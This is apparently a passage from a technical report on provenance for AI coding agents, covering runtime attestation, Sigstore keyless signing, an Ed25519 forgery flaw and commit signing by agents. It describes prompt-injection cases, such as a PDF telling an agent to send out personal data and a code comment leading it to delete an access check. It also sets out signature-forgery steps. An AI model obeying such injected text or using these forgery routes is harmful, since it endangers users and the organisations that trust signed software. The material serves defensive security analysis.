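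KBY Technologies quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". In the example, this principle alone would let Fixer deploy to the billing system, because Alice can. Alice's grant is safer because it limits Fixer's access to what the task needs.

### Attesting to the program that is running

A delegation chain shows that rights reached a particular key, but not which software used it. An attacker who replaced Fixer's code and kept its key would pass every check above. Attestation of the running environment is meant to detect such a replacement.

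Some processors can run a virtual machine in encrypted memory that the computer's owner cannot access. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a digest of the software loaded into it, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. A verifier checks this signature and compares the measurement with the expected value for the approved software. The relying party, which is the service that decides whether to trust the machine, can then use the verifier's answer.

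In Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a key broker releases a decryption key only to a workload that proves which code it is running. A signing service could require the same proof and sign only for an approved build of Fixer.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt at a common format for such evidence about agents. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation (2026) took over its governance in August. The specification is an early draft. In the sample record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the fields include:

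- the agent's name, in SPIFFE form
- the type of processor and the measurement of the software
- the model's name, version and a digest of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network)
- a digest of the policy in force, and whether the software enforced it
- a digest of the tool calls, of which there were three
- the verifier's verdict, "affirming"
- a public key.

A single signed record holds all of this, but the fields rest on different evidence. The processor itself measures the software at startup. The list of tool calls is created later, so its digest is reliable only if the measured software recorded the calls accurately and no call bypassed it. The digest of the weights has a similar problem. The sample names one of Anthropic's Claude models, and if such a model runs on its provider's servers, the processor running the customer's agent can't measure the weights, so the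 provider would have to supply its own attestation.

Another limit, as Confidential AI points out, is that an attestation normally covers only what the processor measures at launch. On the company's own system, two sets of containers on the same machine have the same attestation even when they run different programs, because the machine starts before anyone knows which containers it will run. The company had to build a separate workload identity to distinguish them. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation at launch as well established but continuous attestation during a run as "largely undefined".

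Even perfect measurement wouldn't control the agent's input. An agent reads documents, web pages and tool results, any of which may contain text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Errico gives the example of hidden instructions in a PDF to send personal data to an outside address. Reading the file doesn't change the approved program, model or policy, so the measurement stays the same. Errico concludes that the model can't serve as a security boundary and that a separate component should check each action against a policy before the action takes effect.

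TRACE can help there by showing that a rule against sending personal data outside the company was in force. It would help less if Fixer followed an instruction in a source code comment and deleted the shop's access check, because Alice allowed it to edit that code. OPAQUE's chief executive, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), said that if TRACE were widely used, people could limit what agents may do and "prove what they actually did". Such proof would cover at most the actions that pass through the measured software.

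### Identities that last and identities that end with the task

Fixer could keep one identity for years or get a new one for every bug. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes an agent's identity as a stable anchor that persists while the agent moves between environments and kinds of credential. An administrator can then write one access rule for the agent and search a year of logs for its name. ATTP goes further by scoring each agent's past behaviour and allowing larger actions at higher scores. It also includes a switch for revoking an agent at once. Both the score and the switch would be largely ineffective if the agent could return under a new name.

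A long record of good behaviour can mislead, though. If Fixer's maker replaces the model but keeps the key, the score still reflects the old model's behaviour. A persistent identity also tends to collect permissions, as people add access for one job and forget to remove it. If an identity ends with the task, its permissions end too, and a stolen credential works for only minutes or hours.

Privacy is another reason for short-lived identities, especially for agents that act for private individuals. Suppose Alice's personal agent books an appointment at a clinic, applies for a job and asks a bank about a loan, and signs all three requests with the same key. The organisations could compare public keys and discover they are dealing with the same person, even if the agent never gave her name. Publishing signed records in a public log would let strangers make the same connection. Inside a company,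 Steele's log fields would let a manager reconstruct when an employee used an agent, on which laptop and in which conversations.

Using a different identifier for each organisation would prevent the clinic and the bank from matching keys. OpenID Connect already lets an identity provider give each service a different name for the same human user. The provider keeps the list that connects the names, so it learns about all of Alice's dealings and becomes an attractive target for attackers.

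A company that signs software can combine the two approaches. Fixer can have a lasting name in the company's own records, while each session gets a new session ID and a credential that expires within the hour. AWS's preview similarly uses named workloads and short-lived credentials. The company has to keep the records linking the name to each session and credential for much longer than the credentials last. In the bug fix example, the servers began leaking a week after the release, when the container, the token and the sub-agent would no longer have existed. If the issuer had deleted its record of which session held which credential, the signature on the package would lead to an identifier that nobody could connect to Alice or her request.

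## Short-lived certificates and public signature logs

Sigstore, the public signing service that npm uses for provenance, records its short-lived certificates in public logs that remain available after the certificates expire. Unlike AWS KMS and Microsoft's service, Sigstore never receives the signer's private key. The signer makes a new key for each signature and then throws it away.

### From a token to a log entry

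Suppose Alice's company builds its shop package in a GitHub job, and the job signs the finished package with Cosign, Sigstore's command-line program:

1. Cosign gets an OIDC token from GitHub. The token identifies the job by its repository, its branch and its workflow file, which is the script that defines the job.
2. Cosign makes a new key pair in memory.
3. Cosign signs the identity in the token with the new private key. It sends the token, the public key and this signature to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
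4. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature on the token. It then checks the job's signature with the submitted public key, which should prove that the job has the matching private key.
5. Fulcio issues a certificate containing the public key, the job's identity and the issuer of the token (GitHub), and records it in a public certificate log.
6. Cosign signs the package's digest. It sends a digest of the signature to a timestamp authority and receives a trusted timestamp.
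7. Cosign sends the package's digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures. Rekor returns evidence that it has recorded them.
8. Cosign discards the private key. The job publishes the package with a "bundle", a file that holds the signature, the certificate, the timestamp and the evidence from Rekor.

Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* describes the exchange with Fulcio, and Sigstore's client *Spec* covers the other steps. The certificate Fulcio issues is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.

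An attacker who breaks into the build machine an hour later will find no signing key to steal. If the company used a conventional key, it would have to protect it for years and revoke its certificate after a leak. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, Fulcio issues short-lived certificates to avoid revocation. However, Fulcio accepts a valid token as sufficient proof of identity, so someone who steals the job's token can get a certificate in the job's name.

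The identity in the certificate is the workflow's, so it would be the same whether Alice or her coding agent, Fixer, started the job.

### Checking a certificate that has expired

Suppose the certificate was valid from 10:00 to 10:10 on 5 December, and a customer installs the package in March. As with other timestamped signatures, the customer's client can still accept the signature because it checks whether the certificate was valid at the time in the timestamp. Sigstore's *Timestamps* points out that certificates would otherwise have to last for months or years, and signers would have to re-sign old packages periodically.

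For the shop package, the client makes these checks:

| Check | What the client should find | What the check guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A trusted authority's timestamp of 10:01 on this signature | Signing after the certificate expired |
| Certificate chain | A certificate from Fulcio that was valid at 10:01 and went into the certificate log | A certificate from an untrusted or secret source |
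| Identity and issuer | The shop's release workflow on its main branch, with a token from GitHub | A valid signature by somebody else |
| Log entry | A Rekor entry with this digest, signature and certificate | A signature that the company can't find in the log |
| Signature | A match between the signature, the digest and the certificate's public key | A package that somebody altered |

Software can do most of this without help, but the customer has to supply the expected identity and issuer. Anyone with an account at a supported login provider can get a Fulcio certificate, so an attacker's package can have a valid signature, certificate and log entry in the attacker's own name. For the shop package, the customer might require:

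```
issuer:   https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com
identity: https://github.com/example/shop/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main
```

The customer should get these two lines from somewhere other than the bundle, such as the company's documentation, since an attacker can make a self-consistent bundle. A loose pattern is also risky. DevToCash's tutorial *Cosign Keyless Signing in GitHub Actions* (2026) warns that a pattern ending in `example/*` would accept any workflow on any branch of any repository in the organisation. An agent with permission to push a branch could add its own workflow and sign anything.

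Client software can also get the checks wrong. Debian's *CVE-2026-22703* reports that Cosign versions before 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 could accept a bundle whose Rekor entry contained a different digest, signature and key from the artifact's. An attacker who had already taken over a company's signing identity could attach an unrelated log entry to a forged package, and the company would find no record of the package when it searched the log.

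### Finding one entry among a million

The client needs evidence that Rekor really recorded the entry, but it can't download the whole log for each package. Rekor therefore arranges its entries in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. With four entries, the tree looks like this, where H is a hash function and h1 to h4 are the digests of the entries:

```
           root = H(H12, H34)
          /                  \
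  H12 = H(h1, h2)      H34 = H(h3, h4)
     /      \             /      \
    h1      h2           h3      h4
```

Suppose the shop package is entry 3. Its inclusion proof consists of h4 and H12. The client computes h3 from the entry, combines it with h4 to get H34, and combines that with H12 to get the root. If the result equals the root that Rekor signed, entry 3 is in the tree. An attacker who changed the digest in entry 3 would also change h3, H34 and the root, so the computed root would no longer match the signed one.

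Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so four entries need two hashes, eight need three, and a million (about 2²⁰) need about 20. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a million entries takes 640 bytes, compared with 32 megabytes for a list of a million digests. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the log returns the proof when it accepts an entry, and users should store the proof with the package. The customer can then check the proof without contacting Rekor.

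An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to one particular tree. A dishonest log operator could sign the roots of two trees, then show the customer the one with a forged entry and Alice's company the one without it. The usual protection is independent witnesses, who check that each new tree only adds to the previous one before signing its root too. Sigstore planned to build witnessing into Rekor v2, the redesigned log, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* lists it as a feature.

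The tree doesn't prove when an entry arrived either. The original Rekor timestamped each entry from its own clock but stored the timestamp outside the tree, so the operator could change it later without detection, as Sigstore acknowledges. Rekor v2 doesn't timestamp entries, so its users need a timestamp from a separate authority. This removes a weak source of evidence, but the client then depends on that authority's timestamp alone to show that signing happened within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime.

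### Watching the logs

Sigstore's logs can help a company detect misuse, but they don't prevent it. If a thief steals the build job's token and signs a back door, Fulcio records the certificate, Rekor records the signature, and both entries look like those of a real release. The company can notice the extra signature if it made 40 releases last month but finds 41 Rekor entries under its workflow's identity. Unlike a CloudTrail entry, a Rekor entry contains the digest and the signature, so the company can identify the entry that matches none of its packages and warn customers about a file with that digest.

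According to Sigstore, Fulcio does not look for suspicious certificates, so users are responsible for making this comparison to find unauthorised ones issued to their identities. If no outside party monitors the logs, misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor may also go unnoticed. A company can automate the work with rekor-monitor, an open-source tool that supports Rekor v2. It can't search Rekor v2 for its own name, because Sigstore removed the search index in that version and has not yet released the separate service it promised as a replacement.

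Regular monitoring can detect an unexpected entry only after the file has been signed, and by then a customer may already have installed it.

### A signed description of an agent

The same procedure can protect agent cards, which agents from different teams can present to each other when they work together. An agent card is a file that lists what the agent is, what it can do and where to send it requests. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes an attacker who replaces a stored card with one that can redirect requests to the attacker or contain harmful tool descriptions.

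Suppose Fixer's card gives its address as `fixer.example.com`, and an attacker changes it to `fixer.attacker.example`. Other agents would then send their source code to the attacker. Checking Fixer's running program wouldn't reveal the change, because the attacker changed only the card.

Red Hat's engineers dealt with this in Rossoctl, a program that manages agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers. A GitHub workflow signs the card through Sigstore and adds provenance, including the repository and commit that produced the card. Rossoctl puts the card's fields into a standard layout before checking the digest. Otherwise, reordering the fields would change the digest and make the signature fail, even if their contents were unchanged.

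Before Rossoctl activates a signed card, it does the following:

1. It reads the bundle and loads the Sigstore keys and certificates that it trusts.
2. It checks the signature against the certificate from Fulcio.
3. It compares the signer's identity with the expected repository and workflow.
4. It confirms that Rekor recorded the signing.
5. It extracts the repository and commit from the provenance.

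The altered address changes the card's digest, so the signature check fails. With audit mode off, the altered card never becomes active. In audit mode, Rossoctl records the failure but activates the card anyway, so that teams can find problems without stopping their agents.

However, Rossoctl still accepts cards that have no Sigstore bundle, even with audit mode off. Red Hat chose this so that teams could adopt signing gradually, but it also gives attackers an easy way around the check. Anyone who can change the address in the stored card can usually delete the bundle too, and Rossoctl would then treat the card as an old one that nobody had signed yet. Its status page would show that the card had no provenance, but the card would still work. A company that has finished signing its cards should therefore reject unsigned ones. Red Hat describes stricter checks as a possible later addition,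 and Rossoctl's design leaves room for them.

Rossoctl separately checks the running agent using SPIFFE identities. The Sigstore signature shows which workflow built the card, and the SPIFFE check shows that the card belongs to the program presenting it. Red Hat notes that neither proves an agent has the skills its card lists. If Fixer's developers claim that it can review cryptographic code, the workflow will sign that claim even if it's false.

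Red Hat says this method leaves "nothing to rotate, nothing to store in a vault, nothing to leak". That is largely true of private keys, but the job still has an OIDC token while it runs. A thief with the token could normally sign only until the token and the resulting certificate expired, but a flaw in Sigstore removed that limit.

### How one signature came to fit every file

On 3 December 2026, Chainguard, which sells secured open-source software, disclosed in *No, not RSA-2048* that an attacker with one stolen token could have kept forging Sigstore signatures indefinitely. The flaw involved Ed25519, a widely used form of the EdDSA technique in NIST's standard.

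Signers using Sigstore can choose among several fixed combinations of signature algorithm and hash function, such as Ed25519 with SHA-512, as the security firm Trail of Bits explains in *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026). This stops a signer from combining a good signature algorithm with a broken hash function, but it doesn't ensure that the signer's public key is sensible.

An Ed25519 public key is a point on an elliptic curve. Two points on the curve can be added to get a third, and everyone uses the same starting point, B. The private key is a number a, and the public key is A = a·B, which means B added to itself a times. Computing A from a is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find a from A on an ordinary computer.

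To sign a message, the signer picks a one-time number r and computes:

```
R = r·B
h = hash of R, A and the message
S = r + h·a
```

The signature consists of R and S. (The sum for S wraps round at a very large fixed number, like hours on a clock.) A recipient who knows A can compute h and check that:

`S·B = R + h·A`

The two sides are equal for a genuine signature because S·B = (r + h·a)·B = r·B + h·(a·B) = R + h·A. The message affects the check only through h. If somebody changes the message, h changes and the old S no longer satisfies the equation.

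The curve also has an identity point, which behaves like zero in ordinary addition. Adding it to another point changes nothing, and multiplying it by any number gives the identity point again. If A is the identity point, h·A is too, whatever the value of h, and the check becomes:

`S·B = R`

The message no longer affects verification, so anyone can choose a number S, compute R = S·B, and have a signature that is valid for every message under this public key. The simplest choice is S = 0, which makes R the identity point. The 64-byte signature is then the byte 01 followed by 63 zero bytes.

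Small numbers show the same effect. Suppose points are just the numbers 0 to 12, sums wrap round at 13, and B is 1. This would give no security, but the arithmetic of the check is the same. Let h be 2 for the original file and 5 for an altered one:

| Public key A | Signature (R, S) | Original file, h = 2 | Altered file, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (3, 11) | 3 + 2·4 = 11, equal to S, so valid | 3 + 5·4 = 23, which wraps to 10, so invalid |
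| 0, the identity | (3, 3) | 3 + 2·0 = 3, equal to S, so valid | 3 + 5·0 = 3, equal to S, so valid |

Sigstore accepted the identity point as a public key when somebody submitted it. An honest signer's software would never produce that key, but an attacker can use different software.

### How the timestamp kept the certificate alive

A signature that fits every file would be much less useful if the certificate really stopped working after ten minutes. Chainguard attributes the lasting access to the combination of this key with Sigstore's handling of timestamps. Under the rules in Sigstore's client specification, the attack could run as follows:

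1. At 10:00 on 5 December, the attacker sends Fulcio the stolen token with the identity point as the public key. Fulcio asks for a signature on the token's identity as proof that the sender has the private key. The fixed signature fits that message too, so Fulcio issues a certificate that is valid until 10:10.
2. At 10:02, the attacker sends a digest of the fixed signature to a timestamp authority and receives a genuine timestamp.
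3. In March, the attacker writes a new malicious program and attaches the old certificate, the fixed signature and the old timestamp.

A customer's client would confirm that the signature existed at 10:02 on 5 December, that the certificate was valid then, and that the identity and issuer are as expected. The signature would also match the new program, because it matches everything. The attacker could repeat the last step for years without another token.

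The timestamp is weak because it covers only the signature. Sigstore recommends timestamping the signature because this proves that the signature, rather than just the file, existed at the stated time. With an ordinary key, the signature depends on the file, so a timestamp on the signature effectively dates both. When the key is the identity point, the signature no longer depends on the file. A timestamp covering both the signature and the package's digest would not have matched the new program.

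Rekor could have limited the damage in some cases. A client that requires a log entry checks that the digest in the entry matches the file, so the attacker would have to submit a new entry for the new program. The original Rekor would date that entry in March, and some clients, such as Sigstore's Python client, reject an entry dated outside the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. Rekor v2 entries have no date, so the client would have to rely on the reused timestamp alone. The company could still discover the forgery by monitoring Rekor for entries under its own identity. But the specification also lets clients accept a timestamp without any Rekor entry, and a forgery aimed at those clients would leave no public record beyond Fulcio's original certificate.

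Chainguard found the flaw with Harness, its AI system for testing open-source software. Harness builds each project inside an isolated virtual machine and has an AI model look for weaknesses in the running program. It repeats every suspected attack in a fresh virtual machine, and a human engineer then reviews the result. Chainguard sells Harness, so the disclosure is also an advertisement for it, but Sigstore's maintainers released coordinated fixes for the Go, Rust and Python software on 22 November, the day they received the report. The public advisory followed on 3 December.

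A fix has to cover the curve's seven other points of small order as well as the identity point. Adding one of these points to itself two, four or eight times gives the identity point. If such a point is the public key, a fixed signature is valid for one file in two, four or eight, depending on the point. An attacker could change a comment in a program a few times until the signature was valid.

Anyone can search Fulcio's public certificate log for past attacks, since a certificate with one of these keys would still be there. Chainguard did a similar search in 2022, when some faulty software accepted a signature made of two zeros for any message. Its *Is Sigstore susceptible to psychic signatures?* reports finding no such signatures in Rekor's data.

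### What a ten-minute lifetime protects

A short lifetime works well against theft of the private key after the certificate expires. If the key leaks a day after signing, a thief can't get a timestamp from within the ten minutes, so a correct client rejects the new signature. That protection depends on the client's time check, which has failed in other Sigstore software. Corgea's *Sigstore Java has a vulnerability with bundle verification of integratedTime* describes a flaw in version 2.0.0 of the Java client that let a thief with a stolen temporary key reuse an old certificate. NVD's *CVE-2026-54787 Detail* reports that versions of the Go client before 1.2.1 could accept new signatures from an expired key that the user managed without a certificate.

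A shorter certificate lifetime would hardly have helped against the Ed25519 attack. If Fulcio's certificates had lasted one minute, the attacker would only have had to request the timestamp within that minute. Chainguard says that neither the unusual key nor the timestamp design was broken on its own. That is a fair description of the timestamp design, which is sound as long as a signature fits only one file. But accepting the key seems to have been a flaw in itself, because a certificate authority has no reason to certify a key that lets anyone sign.

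Expiry also can't replace every use of revocation. A company that learns its build token was stolen can stop new certificates from being issued to the thief by securing the build job, but customers' clients will still accept whatever the thief signed during the ten minutes the certificate was valid. To block those files, the company has to find their digests or the certificate in the logs and get its customers to reject those specific digests or that certificate.

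## Signed commits from coding agents

A signature on the shop package covers only the finished file. To find out how the access check disappeared, an investigator has to find the commit that removed it. Git, the program most software teams use to record changes to source code, can attach a signature to each commit.

### What a commit signature covers

Git stores a commit as a short text. Suppose Fixer deletes the access check while fixing a rounding error, and Git signs the commit with Alice's key. Leaving out the signature, the commit might look like this:

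```
tree 9f1c...
parent 41d0...
author Fixer <fixer@example.com> 1796464500 +0000
committer Alice <alice@example.com> 1796464500 +0000

Fix rounding error in shop basket

Co-authored-by: Alice <alice@example.com>
```

iter.ca's *Forging signed commits on GitHub*, a developer's account of a security flaw, explains that the signature goes in an extra header and covers every other line. The tree line is a digest of all the project's files after the change. The parent line is the digest of the previous commit, so the commits form a hash chain. Alice's signature therefore also covers the project's whole history up to this commit, even if she never read most of it. The author is whoever wrote the change, and the committer is whoever recorded it in Git. The long numbers are times, in seconds since the start of 1970.

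The signature covers neither the account that uploaded the commit nor the pull request, the page where somebody proposes a change and others review it. *The Attribution Problem* (kody-w, 2026) describes 338 lines that Claude Code wrote and proposed to another project under kody-w's name. The project merged them, and kody-w found out weeks later. The pull request's description disclosed that Claude Code had generated the change, but the commit's author was kody-w, and a signature on the commit would not have protected the disclosure.

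An unsigned commit doesn't prove who made it or when, because Git lets users enter any name, email address and date. GitHub uses the name and email address to generate links to user profiles, according to Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), so a commit with a false author can link to the real person's account. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines a commit in the name of Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the software company Vercel, who didn't make it.

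A valid signature doesn't prove that a commit's author field is correct. *Devin GitHub integration*, Cognition's documentation for its coding agent Devin, notes that GitHub checks the signature against the committer's email address. A developer could therefore name Copilot as the author and herself as the committer, sign with her own key, and get a "Verified" mark under GitHub's default settings. Reviewers need to check who the committer is as well as look for the mark.

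A commit's signature can't cover itself, but Git includes the signature when it computes the commit's hash, which identifies the commit. Anyone who can rewrite the signature in another valid form can therefore give the same content a second hash. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (2026) presents three ways to do this, which together work for every signature scheme GitHub verifies, and GitHub marked each altered commit "Verified". If the company used only the hash to block the commit that deleted the access check, an attacker could bring back the same change under a different hash.

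### How Copilot came to sign its commits

In June 2025, safnet's *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* showed how easily a person could pose as GitHub's own coding agent. A developer had Copilot work on an issue, downloaded the result, and copied the agent's identity from it into a new commit. On GitHub, the new commit looked like Copilot's work. It had no "Verified" mark, but neither did Copilot's real commits, because Copilot couldn't sign at the time.

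The developer found no way to exempt Copilot alone from the repository's rule requiring signed commits, so they had to switch the rule off to accept Copilot's real pull request. They decided this was worth it because of the team's code reviews, security scans and build controls. But switching off the rule also allowed unsigned commits from people.

In November 2025, GitHub began letting administrators exempt Copilot from selected repository rules while keeping those rules for people. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* explains that the agent had previously been disabled automatically in any repository with a rule it couldn't follow. Exempting Copilot was safer than dropping the signing rule altogether, but its commits remained unsigned, so anyone reading the history later still had to rely on the author field.

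In March 2026 Copilot began including a link to its session logs in each commit message, under the label `Agent-Logs-Url`. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* describes Copilot as the author of these commits and the person who gave it the task as the co-author. A reviewer could follow the link to find the reasons for a change, but while the commits were unsigned, an impostor could have copied a link from a real commit.

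Copilot has signed every commit since April 2026, and GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* notes that the agent can now work in repositories that require signatures. The signature also protects the log link from later changes. A new unsigned commit in Copilot's name is therefore a warning sign. However, an impostor could date a false commit to 2025, when Copilot didn't sign, so a reviewer should go by when the commit reached GitHub rather than the date it contains.

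### How Cursor, Claude Code and Devin sign

Cursor's cloud agents run in virtual machines that the company manages. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, the agents sign every commit with an Ed25519 key backed by an HSM, and customers don't have to set anything up. On GitHub, both the author and the committer are "Cursor Agent". Because the key is Cursor's, a reviewer can tell from the "Verified" mark that the commit came from Cursor but not which customer's agent made it.

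Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a remote signing service for its cloud sessions. A company can also run these sessions on its own machines and have the software that manages them, called the runner, set up Git in the same way. Anthropic describes the arrangement in its deployment guide for such machines:

1. Claude runs Git's commit command, with "Claude" as the user name.
2. Git passes the commit to a small signing program that the runner manages.
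3. The program requests a signature from Anthropic's signing service, using the session's own credentials.
4. GitHub checks the signature against a public key that Anthropic has published.

In sessions that Anthropic hosts, the signing key stays outside the isolated environment where the agent works, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*. An agent that follows a malicious instruction therefore can't copy the key.

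However, the signature doesn't prove that Claude made the commit. A company can have the runner execute the company's own scripts before or after a session, and in recent versions the signing service also signs commits from those scripts as if they came from the session. A reviewer could therefore see a verified commit from "Claude" that an ordinary script made.

Devin can sign commits without a remote service. The customer creates a GitHub account and a key pair for Devin, then stores the private key as a secret that every new session loads. An agent that can run commands could probably copy this shared key. GitHub marks the commits "Verified" only if Devin is the committer. If a user chooses a setting that makes the user the committer, the committer's email address no longer matches the key and verification fails.

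Setting up a signing key isn't always enough to get an agent's signed commits into a repository. In *Codex Web creates empty branches in repositories with required signed commits*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent reports that signing worked inside the agent's environment, but the signed commit never reached GitHub.

### Whose key should the agent use?

When Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer, it uses that person's Git settings, including the signing key, as DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control* explains. Together with the cloud agents, this gives three possible arrangements:

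| Arrangement | What "Verified" tells a reviewer | Who could forge it | Old commits after withdrawal of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses Alice's key | Alice, or a program with access to her key, signed the commit | Any program on her laptop that can use the key | GitHub keeps the mark. Other checkers have to reconsider all of Alice's commits, including those she wrote herself |
| The platform signs for the agent | The platform's service accepted a signing request | A thief with a session's credentials, an insider, or someone who finds a flaw in the service | GitHub keeps the mark. Other checkers have to reconsider commits for every customer who relied on the key |
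| The agent has its own key | Someone with access to that agent's key signed the commit | Anyone who copies the key, or any session that can use it | GitHub keeps the mark. Other checkers have to reconsider only that agent's commits |

Using Alice's key takes the least work but gives the weakest evidence. Moving the key to a remote HSM, as in Keyfactor's *Sign Git Commits*, would stop Fixer from copying it, but Fixer could still request signatures under Alice's login.

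A platform can keep its key away from the agents, but a mistake in its signing service can affect many people at once. GitHub had such a flaw in 2023, in a service that signed commits from Codespaces, its cloud development environment. The service received the whole commit, checked that the author was the logged-in user, and signed with GitHub's own key. iter.ca got past the check with two author lines:

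```
author  <victim@example.com> 1682188800 +0000
committer GitHub <noreply@github.com> 1682188800 +0000
author attacker <attacker@example.com> 1682188800 +0000
```

The first author line had an email address but no name, so the service's check skipped it and approved the second. Git used the first line and ignored the second. This produced a commit with a valid GitHub signature that named the victim as its author. GitHub fixed the flaw in June 2023 and paid a $10,000 reward. A signing service can check more when it receives the whole commit instead of only a digest, but it has to read the commit exactly as Git does.

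Some services have users register the service's signing key as their own. Aikido is a security tool that proposes code changes, and according to its *Signed Commits*, GitLab users who want its commits signed must add Aikido's key to their own profiles. Each user then trusts Aikido not to sign anything else in their name.

A separate key for each agent gives the most precise attribution, and the company can withdraw one agent's key without stopping the others. But somebody has to create, register and replace all these keys, which is impractical for agents that exist for only one task. Devin uses one key for all of a customer's sessions as a compromise. The best option for most companies is probably a platform key that agents can't read, combined with a reliable record of which session each request came from.

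### GitHub's lasting verification records

GitHub keeps the "Verified" mark on old commits because it stores the result of its first successful check. It verifies the signature when somebody uploads a signed commit and records the time of the check. Nobody can edit this record, which also applies to the commit in the repository's forks (linked copies). GitHub introduced these records so that commits would keep their status after a key change (*Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview*, 2024). For older commits, GitHub creates the record the next time it verifies the signature, for instance when somebody views the commit.

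This makes routine key changes easier. When Homebrew (2025), which distributes software for Macs and Linux, moved its automated account BrewTestBot to a new type of key, it planned to revoke the old one. It expected only people who checked its commits by hand to notice, because GitHub would keep the verified mark on commits it had already verified.

The same records can make a thief's commits look trustworthy. Suppose an attacker steals Alice's key on Monday and uploads a signed back door, and Alice revokes the key on Tuesday. GitHub won't check the commit again, so the back door remains "Verified". An investigator would have to list every commit that GitHub has verified with Alice's key since the theft. The `verified_at` field helps because GitHub sets it, whereas a thief can choose the dates inside the commit.

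The record also stays on GitHub when a customer copies the repository, so a customer who checks the copy's signatures with Git has to decide separately whether to accept a revoked key.

### Co-author lines

The co-author line in the example is part of the commit message, so the signature protects it. If somebody replaced Alice's name with Bob's after signing, the signature would no longer verify, but it would verify if the signer had entered Bob's name originally.

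The reliability of the line therefore depends on how the signer gets the name. Cursor adds the person who started the agent if it can identify them, but adds nobody when a service account starts the agent. On a company's own machines, Claude Code's runner takes the session creator's email address from an environment variable. An agent can usually change environment variables for the commands it runs, so it might be able to name somebody else unless the signing service checks the line.

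Leaving an agent's name out of a commit can be as misleading as a false attribution. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which language models generated every commit. Of its 2,778 commits, 464 came from accounts named after agents, and another 324 had a co-author line naming an agent. The other 1,990 named only people, and signing them would still have left the agents unnamed. *AgenTag* (2026) instead tries to identify agents from patterns in their changes, because the account that submits a change doesn't reliably show who wrote it.

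### Less careful reviews or easier tracing

Copilot now signs its commits, so they pass rules requiring signed commits that used to block them. Vazquez-Elsayed argues in *Signed Agent Commits Prove Authorship, Not Correctness* that teams already confuse "signed" with "safe". This is a vendor's opinion rather than a measurement. The signing rule never tested quality, so it blocked Copilot's good and bad changes alike.

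There is better evidence that a trusted name can weaken an automated review. SC Media reported a test in which Manifold Security put a trusted developer's name and email address on a malicious commit. An automated reviewer based on Claude approved it because its workflow approved requests from "recognized industry legends". Requiring the real developer's signature would have stopped this forgery. However, a workflow that automatically approved every verified Copilot commit would approve one that deleted an access check.

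Cursor's *Security overview* lists signed commits among its protections against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Signing doesn't prevent such an attack, because Cursor signs the manipulated agent's commits too. The same list includes human review of each change before it is merged, which may catch the harmful code.

Signatures are more useful after something has gone wrong. Florescu (2026), who maintains several open-source projects, describes a worm that put the same malicious commit into five of his repositories within 49 seconds. The commit appeared to come from GitHub's automation account, but it was unsigned. The missing signature was a good reason to investigate. Florescu treats it as proof that the commit didn't come from genuine automation, but a real automated job can also make unsigned commits with ordinary Git commands.

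If an agent signs all its commits, an unsigned commit under its name suggests an impostor. A missing signature is weaker evidence when the commit is attributed to a person, because many people don't sign their commits. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on only 33% of 869,437 commits, and fewer than 20% of committers had any signed commits.

A merge can remove an agent's signatures from its commits. GitHub's "Rebase and Merge" option creates new versions of the commits and leaves them unsigned, because GitHub doesn't have the committer's private key. A company that wants to keep the signatures should avoid this option or at least keep the original commits.

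In the leak, the investigator could use a session link in the signed commit to find the session in which the access check was deleted, as long as the session's history still exists. Cursor keeps conversations indefinitely by default, but some business customers can limit this to 90 days, and users of Claude Code on the web can permanently delete a session. A company that relies on these links should keep its own copies of the histories.

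## Signed build records for packages and releases

An investigator can follow a session link from a commit to the conversation behind it. In the bug fix example, the company also has to show that the package on its leaking servers came from that commit. The commit's signature can't prove this because building the source produces a new file with a different digest, so the evidence has to come from the package's provenance.

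### From the package back to the commit

Provenance is usually an in-toto statement. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which lists the files concerned and their digests. It also has a predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim, and a predicate, which contains the claim. A signature covers the whole statement.

For build records, the usual predicate comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source code to users. A shortened record for the shop package might look like this, with some addresses cut:

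```
{
  "_type": ".../Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "shop-2.4.1.tgz",
    "digest": { "sha256": "7be1..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": ".../provenance/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "externalParameters": { "workflow": {
        "repository": ".../example/shop",
        "ref": "refs/heads/main",
        "path": ".github/workflows/release.yml"
      }},
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
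        "uri": "git+.../example/shop@refs/heads/main",
        "digest": { "gitCommit": "c83a..." }
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": ".../github-hosted" },
      "metadata": { "invocationId": ".../actions/runs/5521" }
    }
  }
}
```

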